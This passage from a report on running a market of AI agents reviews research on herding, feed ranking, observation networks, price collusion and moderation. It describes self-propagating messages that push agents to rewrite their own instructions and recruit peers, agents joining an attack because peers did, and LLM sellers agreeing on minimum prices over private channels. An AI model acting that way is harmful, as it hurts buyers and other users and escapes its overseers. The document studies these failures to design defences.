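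Quality still had some effect. The songs most popular with people who saw no counts rarely did badly and the least popular rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

A false popularity count can also be self-fulfilling. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed 12,207 participants false counts that reversed the songs' real popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

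These experiments measured people's choices, not their beliefs. Nieman Lab's *Can ❤️s change minds?* (2023) reports that seeing many likes did not make people more likely to agree with a post, except among the heaviest social media users.

### The music market with agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the music experiment with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. They generated 48 new songs to reduce the risk that the songs were in a model's training data, and gave the agents titles and lyrics instead of audio. Each agent chose four titles, read their lyrics and decided which songs to recommend.

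For each model, one population did not see how many earlier agents had recommended each song. Eight more populations saw these counts with the titles in random order, and another eight saw them with the most recommended song first.

The agents followed one another more than people had. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the songs' popularity departed from what agents chose when they saw no counts. On average, the departure was about nine times as large as among people when the titles were in random order, and four times as large when they were ranked by popularity. With ranked lists, GPT-5's departure was close to the human figure, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, was more than eight times as large.

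Early choices had a lasting effect. With ranked lists, for all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. With counts alone, this was true of 12 models but not of people.

Errors also lasted longer among agents. In 15 of the 16 copies of the human market, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal during the second half of the experiment. Among agents, it moved closer in some populations and further away in others, and with ranked lists the average change was close to zero. Each population had only 720 agents, so a correction might have come later.

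Ranking the list by popularity pushed 12 of the 13 models further from their independent choices than the counts alone did. This is surprising because most of the models showed little preference for the top of a list when they saw no counts. The instructions told agents that the list ran from most to least recommended, so the agents may have responded to what the order meant rather than to the position itself.

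More capable models herded less, which suggests that better models may reduce the problem on tasks as simple as this one. Agents also herded less when they could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four. An operator could apply this result by letting agents read more listings, which software agents can do easily.

The comparison with people is rough because people listened to music and downloaded it, while agents read lyrics and recommended them, and nothing rewarded an agent for being right. The comparison between agents with and without counts is much more reliable because only the counts differed.

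Suppose the market listed 48 similar laptops in order of sales. The first 30 buyers could strongly influence which sellers succeed, even if the laptops are equally good. A seller with 30 spare accounts could make those first purchases itself.

### What feeds do to people's attitudes

Experiments on real platforms show large effects on what people see and much less consistent effects on what they think. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, removed every reshared post from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook users for three months during the 2020 US election. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news. But neither their political attitudes nor political polarisation changed significantly.

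A companion experiment replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones. According to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023), this also changed what people saw but did not significantly change their polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

A more recent experiment on X did find an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed became more active and moved towards conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and crime. Gauthier and colleagues detected no change in which party people supported.

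According to Nature Asia's summary of the study, X's ranked feed contained more conservative and activist posts and gave less prominence to traditional news outlets. The direction of the effect therefore probably reflects how X ranked posts at the time, and another platform's ranking could shift people in a different direction or not at all.

Switching in the other direction, from a ranked feed to a chronological one, had little effect. Users had started following conservative activists while on the ranked feed, and kept following them after the switch. This may explain why earlier experiments found so little, since they switched ranking off for people who already used it. *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, a 2026 news release from Springer Nature, points out that those experiments could not show whether earlier exposure had already had an effect.

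The order of events could matter on the market for the same reason. If a ranked feed leads agents to add new contacts, those contacts will keep supplying posts after the operator turns the ranking off, so the operator would have to remove the links as well.

An agent can also do harm without holding an attitude. If a buying agent arranging a delivery reads that a courier is bankrupt, it can act on the claim immediately. Among agents, the changes in exposure that these experiments found may therefore matter more than the lack of change in attitude.

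### Recommendations among simulated users

*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) tested recommendations on 100 agents whose opinions about remote work ranged from −1 to +1. At each of 200 steps, one agent wrote a post, and its contacts read it and updated their opinions. The recommendation software either added 200 permanent links before the start or showed each post to four extra agents. It matched agents that had contacts in common, and in some runs it also considered how similar their opinions were.

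Without recommendations, polarisation ended at 0.64 on a scale where 1 means half the agents are at each extreme. Recommendations raised it by 0.05 to 0.12. Some of the increase came from agents reading more posts. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues compared simulations after the same number of readings, the increase was only 0.04 to 0.08. Very large numbers of recommendations sometimes produced less polarisation than moderate numbers, perhaps because agents then met more opponents.

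These agents could not reshare posts, so the experiment shows how extra readers affect opinions but not whether a post spreads widely. The agents' only memory was a description of their current opinion, which may have made their opinions easier to change than people's.

A separate test compared polite posts with versions that added a dismissive sentence. Among readers who disagreed with the author, 53% moved towards the author's view after reading the polite version, compared with 27% after the dismissive one. On the market, the dismissive version could still reach the front page, because objections also count under the ten-reply rule.

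### Ideas that ask agents to pass them on

The posts discussed so far contained no request to spread them. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied messages that urge an agent to adopt a belief or take an action and then to persuade others to do the same. They used a language model to write many such messages and repeatedly revise the ones that spread best, so their results describe messages designed to spread.

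They tested the messages in two settings. In the first, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one of them tried to convert the rest. In the second, two agents talked briefly and then forgot the conversation, except for what they had saved in files. An agent that had adopted the idea then talked to a new agent, and so on down a chain.

The arithmetic of the chain is the same as Watts's. If an agent converts each agent it meets with probability p, the idea spreads when agents typically meet more than 1/p others. Agents that had saved the idea in their standing instructions, which they read every time they start, converted 55% of those they met, so two meetings each would be enough. Agents that had saved it in another file converted only 17%, mostly because they ignored it or forgot to mention it, so each would need about six meetings. An idea can therefore spread much more easily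 if agents may rewrite their own standing instructions.

Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones. In the coding project, a love of whales spread more widely than a belief in AI supremacy, which spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

Newer and more capable models were often, but not always, more resistant. In the chain, GPT-5.4 was about as likely as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to carry out and pass on a requested action, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused completely.

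Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a short paragraph to the agents' instructions, warning them about self-spreading ideas, prevented nearly all of the spread. The warning still worked against new messages that the researchers developed specifically to overcome it. Some warned agents even persuaded the agent that had approached them to delete the idea from its files.

The messages also failed in a setting like the market's board. The researchers built a copy of Moltbook and tried to spread the idea through posts instead of direct conversation. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, unrelated posts distracted them, and their own reposts weakened the idea. The only attempt that moderately succeeded used a program that altered the reader's files, much as an ordinary computer virus does. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts to spread ideas this way but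 no sign that any had worked very well.

This result weakens the assumption behind the figure of 1.15, since agents may be more suspicious of a recommended post than of one from a contact. But believing a short claim about a courier requires much less of an agent than rewriting its own instructions on request. A feed could stop elaborate messages that request such rewrites while still amplifying simple claims.

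Anderson also takes the study as evidence that the risk is currently easy to reduce, but points to related work on influence that passes through hidden associations in ordinary-looking text, which would be much harder to filter. Behaviour can also spread without anyone designing a message to spread it. In the Hugging Face incident, most agents active on the board quickly joined the attack, and at least one justified continuing by saying that its peers were doing the same.

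Warnings may also lead agents to dismiss good information. Hashemi and colleagues cite a study of 23 models in which methods that helped a model resist mistaken peers generally also made it less willing to listen to correct ones. An agent that distrusts every message on the market might ignore a genuine warning about a dangerous battery.

### What the operator can change

The simplest option is to hide the counts, which removes the information that led agents to herd in the music experiment. But this does little if the software still ranks by popularity, and it barely reduced the concentration of attention among Larooij and Törnberg's simulated users. Agents also lose useful information, such as how many buyers a seller has already served.

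The operator could instead ask 100 randomly chosen agents to judge a post without seeing what others think, and publish the counts only afterwards. A random sample of that size usually comes within about 5 percentage points of the answer the whole population would give. This method would not remove mistakes that agents share because they run on the same model. Nobody has yet tested it on a market of agents.

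A delay before reposting slows a post's spread but doesn't stop it, because each sharer still produces as many new sharers. If agents react within a minute, the gun post in the first example reaches its tenth round within ten minutes. If they must wait an hour before each repost, it takes ten hours, which gives a moderator time to look at the post.

The wait could do more if agents had to use it to check the source. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), an analysis of over 35 million public Facebook posts, found that people had not opened about 75% of the links they forwarded. Suppose opening the source lowered an agent's chance of sharing a false claim from 23% to 15%. With five new readers per sharer, each sharer would lead to an average of 0.75 new sharers instead of 1.15, and the claim would die out. The 15% is invented, so the operator would have to measure the real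 effect.

A cap on reposting can limit how many new readers each sharer reaches or how many steps a post travels from its author. If each reader has a 23% chance of sharing, four new readers per sharer produce an average of 0.92 new sharers, while five produce more than 1. A limit on distance works even for a very catchy post. If software blocked reposts more than two steps from the author, the gun post would end with an average of 1 + 2.5 + 4 = 7.5 sharers.

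Agents can get around both caps by retelling the claim in a new post, so the software would also have to recognise close copies. The front page can also defeat a cap, because a post there has 10,000 readers. If each had even a 1 in 1,000 chance of repeating it, ten new posts would follow on average. A cap on reposts couldn't do much good without first removing the rule that promotes any post with ten replies.

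Of the alternatives to ranking by reactions, chronological order is the easiest to explain, and it did more than the other changes to spread attention in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation. But it favours agents that post constantly, so it needs a limit on how often each agent may post. Listings could be ranked by how well each laptop matches what the buyer asked for, which doesn't depend on what earlier buyers did. For the front page, the operator could use the judgements of the 100 agents that had not seen any counts.

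All these measures also slow true information, just as Facebook users whose feeds had no reshared posts knew less about the news. The market therefore needs a separate channel for urgent notices, such as a recall of faulty batteries. The operator checks these notices and sends them to every agent concerned.

Because turning off a ranking may not undo its effects, the operator should open the market with posts in chronological order and no visible counts. Before adding recommendations, it can show sample posts to agents with as many contacts as they would have on the market, measure how often they share them, and multiply that rate by the number of new readers each share would bring. If the product is close to 1 for a typical false claim, the recommendations should reach fewer agents.

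## Choosing how much agents see of one another's actions

Even if the operator hides the counts on posts, agents may still see what particular others did, such as the price a rival charged or which repair shops added nothing to the shared notes. Showing agents more of this can leave all of them worse off, because each changes its choice after seeing what the others chose. A person deciding alone doesn't have this problem, since they can always ignore extra information.

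### When seeing more makes a group do worse

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, tested this by having ten identical agents play six games for 20 rounds each, without exchanging messages. By default, an agent knew only its own history and one anonymous fact about the group's last round, such as the total contributed. After the first round, the researchers added observation links, each of which showed one agent another's past actions but not its earnings. They tried seven numbers of links, from zero to 90, which is enough for every agent to see every other. These tests and others on how to arrange and time the links took 1,080 runs in total.

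One of the six was a public-goods game for ten agents. In each round, every agent has 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The software multiplies the pool by five and splits it equally among the agents, so each token contributed earns the group five tokens but returns only half a token to the agent that gave it. The group therefore earns the most when every agent gives all its tokens, but each agent earns the most by free-riding, which means keeping its own tokens and taking a share of what the others give.

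Without observation links, the group scored 9,299 on average. With all 90 links, it scored 5,514, or 41% less. Under the game's rules, these scores correspond to average contributions of about 13 and 6 tokens per round.

| Game | Do private and common interest agree? | Group's result with all links, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Trying an unknown option whose value is the same for everyone | Mostly | 11% better |
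| Guessing numbers that must add up to a hidden target | Yes | Misses 34% smaller |
| Joining a hunt that succeeds only if all ten join | Yes | No clear trend |
| Contributing to a common pool | No | 41% worse |
| Contributing to a project that pays only above a threshold | Partly | 23% worse |
| Visiting a bar that is pleasant only when less than 70% full | No | 35% worse |

The agents' logs suggest why. In five of the games, agents shifted their behaviour towards that of the agents they observed, more than towards that of the rest of the group. Observation links therefore spread whatever behaviour is already common. In the public-goods game, the common behaviour was giving little, although Ilami and Heydari point out that generosity could have spread the same way. In the bar game, agents moved away from the behaviour they observed, which the game rewards, but when many agents react to the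 same crowd, they can all stay at home the next time.

More links did not always do more harm. In the threshold game, the group's score fell from 3,628 with no links to 3,057 with 40, recovered to 3,572 with 70, and dropped to 2,793 with all 90. Free-riding spread because agents could see one another's actions, but seeing them may also have helped agents work together to reach the threshold. An operator therefore can't assume that slightly reducing what agents see will slightly improve the result.

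All the agents ran on one small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, and the study included only one game in which agents had to spread out. Other models may not show the same division between the two groups of games.

The market has both kinds of situation. When agents look for the right fault code, they all want the same answer, so they lose little by seeing each other's attempts. Writing repair notes is closer to the public-goods game, because one shop spends the time and 3,000 shops benefit. Sellers who use the word "tested" face the same problem, since each saves effort by testing a little less than its rivals.

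Even with no observation links, the agents in the experiment always had an anonymous summary of the group's result. The operator could likewise publish how many repair notes the shops wrote last week without naming the shops that wrote none.

### Who should see whom

Ilami and Heydari also kept the number of links at 40 and tried four arrangements. In the barbell, two clusters of agents mostly observed their own members, with a narrow bridge between the clusters. The second arrangement had hubs, the third gave every agent the same number of links, and the fourth mixed the whole group well.

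The arrangement made little difference where private and common interests agreed. In the other three games, the barbell did worst. The group's score was 30% lower than under the best arrangement in the public-goods game, 33% lower in the bar game and 13% lower in the threshold game. The researchers suggest that agents in each cluster copy one another's bad habits, and too little information crosses the bridge to correct them.

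The evidence that the barbell does worst is strongest in the public-goods game, where it scored 6,189 and the next-worst network scored 8,032. In the threshold game it scored 3,110, just below the 3,135 of the network with equal links, and the gap in the bar game was also small. With only ten agents, the barbell differs from the other networks in several ways at once, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference lowers its scores.

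The arrangement with hubs did best in all three games, which is a reason not to cap hubs. But no agent in these games was trying to push the group in any direction, unlike the committed minorities in the naming games.

### A study in which clusters seemed to protect cooperation

Research on human and animal cooperation suggests the opposite of the barbell result. If cooperators mostly meet one another, they earn more than cheats, so others copy them. Ilami and Heydari's agents could not choose whom to copy based on success, because they saw actions but not earnings.

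*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) reports that clusters protected cooperation among language-model agents too. Fifty agents played the prisoner's dilemma with each of their neighbours. If both agents cooperated, they earned 3 points each, and if both cheated, they earned 1 each. If only one cheated, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing. Each agent had one of 16 personality types and learned what share of its neighbours had cooperated in the previous round.

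When every agent had four neighbours, the agents at both ends cooperated on 48% of the links. This fell to 46% when random shortcuts replaced about a tenth of the links, and to 37% when they replaced about half. Qiu concludes that tight local groups protect cooperators and that shortcuts let cheating reach them.

Qiu's own measurements fit this explanation poorly. The network with the most cooperation had the lowest clustering (how often an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other) of the four tested, at 0.09, compared with 0.34 for the network with a few shortcuts. With two other models, cooperation differed by at most about one percentage point between the same three networks.

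Two other changes had much larger effects. Cooperation fell from about 45% to 25% when Qiu stopped telling agents what their neighbours had done. In a network with hubs, giving the best-connected 10% of agents a cooperative personality raised cooperation from 44% to 68%, and giving them a ruthless one lowered it to 28%.

Visibility therefore helped Qiu's agents and hurt Ilami and Heydari's. The games differ in who benefits from cooperation. Qiu's agents played only with the neighbours they observed, so the benefits of cooperation stayed within a cooperative neighbourhood. In the public-goods game, all ten agents shared the pool, so a generous cluster gave half the value of its contributions to the other cluster and could not exclude free-riders there.

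Personality also matters. About half of Qiu's agents had personality types that cooperated 76% of the time in separate two-player games, so there was a lot of cooperation to observe. Ilami and Heydari's agents had no assigned personalities.

The two studies also varied different information. Qiu removed a summary of what the neighbours had done, while Ilami and Heydari kept a summary and added the records of individual agents. A rule of showing totals but hiding individual records would fit both results, although neither study tested it directly.

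### When it pays to keep a high price

Rival sellers want to observe one another's prices more than any other action. The five laptop sellers from the earlier example pay $200 for each laptop and charge $290. Suppose ten buyers arrive each day and buy from the cheapest seller, or split evenly if all prices are the same. Together the sellers earn 10 × $90 = $900 a day, or $180 each. A seller that drops its price to $289 gets all ten buyers and earns $890 a day until the others notice. Suppose the others then cut their prices to $200 for good, so that nobody earns anything.

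Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on how much the seller cares about later profits. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the value now of a dollar that arrives one round later. A seller with d = 0.9 values a dollar from the next round at 90 cents, perhaps because it needs cash or because the laptop may soon be out of date.

Let n be the number of sellers, P their joint profit per round at the high price, and L the number of rounds before the others see a cut and respond.

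- Keeping the high price is worth (P/n) × (1 + d + d² + …) = (P/n) ÷ (1 − d).
- Undercutting is worth P × (1 + d + … + d^(L−1)) = P × (1 − d^L) ÷ (1 − d).

Keeping the price is at least as good when 1/n ≥ 1 − d^L, which rearranges to:

d^L ≥ 1 − 1/n

The table shows the smallest discount factor at which a seller gains nothing by undercutting.

| Sellers | Others see a cut after 1 round | Others see a cut after 4 rounds |
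|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.904 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.946 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 0.967 |

A high price is harder to keep when there are more sellers or when they take longer to notice undercutting. With five laptop sellers and d = 0.9, keeping the price is worth $180 ÷ 0.1 = $1,800 to each seller. Undercutting is worth about $900 if the others notice after one day, but about $3,100 if they take four days.

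*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two sellers when a rival notices each price cut only with some probability. If undercutting doubles a seller's profit and competition reduces profit to zero, then under the paper's formula d must be at least 1 ÷ (1 + that probability). The minimum is 0.5 when the rival always notices, 0.8 when it notices one cut in four, and 0.91 when it notices one in ten.

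These formulas show when a high price can last, but not whether agents will arrive at one. Jenkins's *Critical Mass* proposes a more general threshold of agents, links and capacity to communicate, above which collusion sustains itself. Simulations support this theory, but someone would need to test it on working agents before an operator could use it to set a safe number of links.

### What pricing agents did when they could see every price

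Economists were studying collusion between pricing programs before language models could set prices. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs could learn by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price. The programs also learned to punish a rival's price cut before returning to the high price, but they needed very long training.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents running on GPT-4 into the same simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, but could not send messages. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices still settled above the competitive level.

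The wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated the importance of profit, the two sellers' combined profit was close to a monopolist's. When they instead mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker version of the same pattern. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit-focused instructions and in 29% of runs with the instructions about lower prices.

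Fish and colleagues also found that agents wrote about avoiding price wars. To test whether these statements affected prices, they went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and continued from there. The agents then set higher prices. The main results also held with the newer GPT-5.2.

Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a similar game, where all paid the same wholesale price. With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny through a public list. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, because sellers of identical goods also end up at the same price when they compete hard. The explicit agreement is much clearer evidence, and it suggests that private messages between rival sellers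 add a risk even where there is a public price list.

### How much depends on the model and the number of sellers

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four sellers that saw all prices but could not communicate. The models were the cheapest versions from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 nano. In the table, 0% is the profit under competition and 100% is a monopolist's profit. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

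| Models running the four sellers | Profit on this scale | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers made little profit because they charged too much, not because they competed. Their prices drifted above the monopoly price, and many customers bought nothing.

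Taken together, Lee's mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than those in which all sellers used the same model. Which models were combined mattered more than whether the market was mixed. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers colluded more than four Gemini or four Claude sellers did. The market with one seller of each model was close to competitive on average, although 3 of its 20 runs ended near monopoly profits.

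Adding sellers also has mixed effects. Keppo and colleagues tested groups of two to five agents running on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They compared every group's prices with the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers join. The last two columns below therefore use the competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from the same demand formula.

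| Sellers | Price they reached | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

The five sellers never settled on a common price, so their figure is the lowest price in the final round, which was still well above the competitive level. The drop in price from three sellers to five agrees with the formula, but the rise from two to three does not. An operator that sees five rival sellers for a laptop cannot conclude that buyers are getting a competitive price.

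Lee also cites some evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations with a single local rival and found that profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### Copying may matter more than punishment

The formula assumes that sellers keep a high price because they expect rivals to punish a cut. Lee's data suggest that this assumption often fails. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. A seller could often have undercut them without starting a price war.

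Undercutting was also less tempting than in the laptop example, because the products differed and some buyers would stay with a more expensive seller. In Lee's market, a seller that cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 would raise its profit per round from 0.20 to 0.34, whereas in the simple formula its profit would quadruple. Under competition, it would earn 0.08 per round. With these figures, Keppo and colleagues' formula for cases where detection is certain shows that the seller needs a discount factor of about 0.54 to resist that cut, instead of 0.75.

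Starting prices seem to explain part of the outcome. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. The sellers then lowered their prices together and stopped, usually within 30 rounds. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, they never lowered their prices, and each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, yet the agents described this as a stable cooperative outcome. Neither greed nor fear of punishment explains a price that costs both sellers and buyers money.

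A visible price can therefore matter just because it gives other agents something to copy, as visible contributions did in the public-goods game. If so, hiding prices might help even where sellers are so patient that a delay wouldn't tempt them to undercut each other.

### Hiding prices from a rival

Keppo and colleagues tested part of this idea by hiding the rival's prices from one of two sellers. The average price fell from 22% above the competitive level to 7% above it. In a typical run, the seller that could not see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60 and did not respond to the other's attempts to lead prices up. The other seller eventually stopped these attempts and undercut it at $1.55.

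With GPT-5-mini, the same change lowered the average price from 57% above the competitive level to 42%. The sellers still charged about $2.09, more than the monopoly price of $1.92. Hiding prices from one seller helped with both models but was far from enough with the more capable one. None of these experiments hid prices from every seller, although a market operator would be more likely to do that.

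Differences in patience between sellers also lowered prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient seller with one told to care only about immediate profit, prices were 10% above the competitive level instead of 22%. Buyers on the market may benefit more from a trader who has to clear old stock this week than from another patient one.

### What buyers and auditors still need to see

The market cannot hide all its prices, because a buying agent has to compare offers. A household that has never bought a refurbished laptop also needs past prices to judge whether $290 is reasonable. Anyone investigating collusion needs even more detail, including who changed which price and when.

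Reading the agents' reasoning cannot replace checking their prices for collusion. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared the stated reasoning of nine models with their pricing and found that an agent can describe honestly how it sets prices and still set collusive ones.

The operator can resolve much of the conflict by giving different information to different users.

| Information | Buyers | Rival sellers | Auditor |
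|---|---|---|---|
| Current prices | Private quotes from several sellers | Only their own | All, immediately |
| Past sale prices | Monthly average for similar laptops | The same average | Every sale, with seller and time |
| Whether goods matched their description | Each seller's record | The same record | Full details |
| Repair notes written | Weekly total | Weekly total | Each shop's contribution |

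Private quotes would replace the public list of prices. A buying agent describes the laptop it wants, and several sellers reply without seeing one another's offers. A seller can then undercut the others without them immediately seeing its lower price. Collecting quotes this way would be tedious for a person, but a software agent can ask 20 sellers in seconds.

The main weakness is that a seller can pose as a buyer. If each of the five laptop sellers uses a second account to request one quote a day from every rival, they will all see any price cut within a day. The operator could limit how many quotes an account may request without buying, or ask for a small deposit. Either measure also burdens honest buyers who are only comparing prices.

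Operators also need to be careful with averages of past prices, because a narrow average can reveal one seller's price cut. Suppose the operator publishes a daily average for one laptop that only five sellers offer. If one seller cuts its price from $290 to $280 and makes all ten sales, the average falls by $10 and the cut is obvious. If the operator instead publishes a monthly average for all 200 laptop sellers, who together sell 12,000 laptops a month, a cut that lasts all month and wins 300 sales lowers the average by only 300 × $10 ÷ 12,000 = $0.25. Sellers would learn almost nothing from this, but buyers would get a rougher guide to what a particular laptop is worth.

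Delaying the release of prices is simpler but may achieve little. Under the formula, five sellers with a discount factor of 0.99 per day can keep their high price unless a price cut stays hidden for more than 22 days. A seller that suddenly loses all its buyers will suspect a cut long before then.

An operator that keeps a public price list can still stop rivals from matching a price cut within a minute by letting sellers change prices only once a day, all at the same moment. A seller that cuts its price would then keep the extra buyers for a full day. By the same formula, this would tempt only sellers with a discount factor below 0.8 per day, such as a trader in a hurry, to cut prices, but it takes no information away from buyers.

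The operator could also add a seller that doesn't follow the others. Garra tested several measures, and adding a participant that set random prices lowered the other sellers' prices the most. On the market, someone would have to buy and sell real laptops at those prices and bear the losses, and an operator that did this would be competing with its own customers.

Telling agents not to collude gave less consistent results. In Garra's experiment, a warning in the instructions lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues found that a similar instruction brought GPT-5-mini's prices down almost to cost. On the market, the sellers' owners write the instructions and profit from high prices, so a warning would probably have to be enforced with penalties, like those in the governed market of *Institutional AI*.

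An auditor with the full data should compare prices with costs instead of looking for unusually high profits. Lee's GPT sellers made less profit than they would have under competition, yet charged more than a monopolist would. Also, the seller that earns the most may not be the one that raised the price. When Gemini shared a market with Claude or DeepSeek, it tended to set the high price, while its rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the sales.

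## Assigning moderation and responsibility for the whole

An auditor who finds that five sellers have stopped competing can do little unless someone has the power to fine or suspend them. The market's operator must decide who holds such powers, what agents may correct for themselves, and who is responsible when the population causes harm that no single agent intended. Wikipedia's editors have had to make the same decisions for people, and several experiments from 2026 tested what works on agents.

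### Cheap undoing on Wikipedia

Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit almost any article, and limits the harm by making damage easier to repair than to cause. The software saves every version of an article, with the time of each change and the editor's name or network address. Any editor can restore an earlier version in seconds without asking permission, and someone else can reverse a mistaken repair just as easily.

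Programs do much of this work. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that one program, ClueBot NG, was removing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. It caught only the most obvious cases and left the rest to human editors.

On the market, a delay of a few minutes could make moderation much harder. In the earlier example, a false claim about a courier doubled with each round of reposting. If a round takes one minute, a program that hides the first post within five seconds stops the claim before it spreads, while a moderator who arrives after ten minutes has about 2,000 posts to remove.

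The operator can't undo every action. Hiding a post doesn't remove its claim from the memory of agents that have already read it, and a laptop that has shipped can't be recalled. But the operator can make more actions reversible by delaying their last step, for example by holding each payment for two days before passing it to the seller.

### Why anyone bothers to enforce a rule

Enforcing a rule takes time and may provoke retaliation against the enforcer, while everyone else shares the benefit. The sociologist James Coleman argued that people enforce rules anyway when they have close ties to others who will reward them for it.

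Suppose a seller lists untested laptops as "tested", which costs two honest sellers, B and C, $20 each in lost business. Reporting the seller would cost B $25, so B keeps quiet. But C could do B a favour in return for reporting, such as passing on a customer C can't serve, that costs C $10 and is worth $30 to B. B then gains $20 + $30 − $25 = $25 by reporting, and C gains $20 − $10 = $10. The arrangement depends on B and C knowing each other well enough for B to expect the favour.

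*Testing Coleman's Social-Norm Enforcement Mechanism* (Piskorski and Gorbatâi, 2017) looked for this pattern in Wikipedia's records. Under one of the site's norms, editors should discuss a good-faith change they dislike instead of simply undoing it. When an editor broke this norm, a third editor sometimes punished the violation by restoring the lost work, and others might later reward that third editor by doing the same for them. As Coleman's theory predicts, editors whose past collaborators had also worked with one another suffered fewer violations, and people in such groups more often punished violations and rewarded the punishers.

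Close ties can also sustain a bad norm. Five sellers who know each other well could use the same exchange of favours to punish any seller that cuts its price. An operator that relies on agents to police one another therefore needs a way to enforce rules that a close group would rather ignore.

### What fast enforcement cost Wikipedia

Wikipedia's defences also drove away well-meaning newcomers. For each half-year from 2001 to 2011, Halfaker, his colleagues and a group of volunteers rated the first edits of 100 newcomers without seeing the dates. About 80% of newcomers were acting in good faith in early 2006, and that share stayed roughly the same afterwards. But between early 2006 and early 2007, the proportion of these good-faith newcomers who had an early edit reverted (completely undone) rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The proportion still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to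 11.7%.

Each of these percentages comes from only about 80 people, but the larger sample of 1,708 well-meaning newcomers from all years shows the same pattern. After adjusting for the year and several other factors, newcomers who were reverted had about 40% lower odds of staying. The reverts may not explain all of this difference, because newcomers who made weaker edits may also have been less committed. The odds were lower still for those reverted with semi-automatic tools, but how much lower is very uncertain.

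The tools also made editors less likely to discuss a revert with the newcomer. When a newcomer raised a revert on the article's discussion page, editors who had reverted by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Editors using Huggle, a program for judging edits as quickly as possible, replied 7% of the time on average. The main fully automatic programs could not reply, although Halfaker and colleagues counted 918 newcomers who tried to start a discussion after a program reverted them.

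Newcomers also had less chance to change the rules. Editors accepted 12% of the 217 policies proposed in 2005 but only about 7.5% of those proposed from 2007 on, and by 2011 proposals had fallen to 16 a year.

A household whose first listing is removed without explanation may get discouraged and send its agent to another market. An agent that receives no reason also can't correct the listing, and may post it again in different words. The market's program should therefore report which rule a listing broke and what change would make it acceptable, which takes almost no extra work.

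### A written ban and an enforced one

In the pricing experiments described earlier, telling agents not to collude worked unevenly. *Institutional AI* compares a written ban with one that carries penalties. In each run, two agents acted as rival firms, each choosing how much to make of the same two products. Prices fell as total output rose. Such firms can collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in a different product.

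The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, with 90 runs under each of three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, the agents' instructions prohibited collusion and warned that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, software detected signs of market division and applied penalties. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe) by comparing the firms' output with what competing firms would have produced.

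| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
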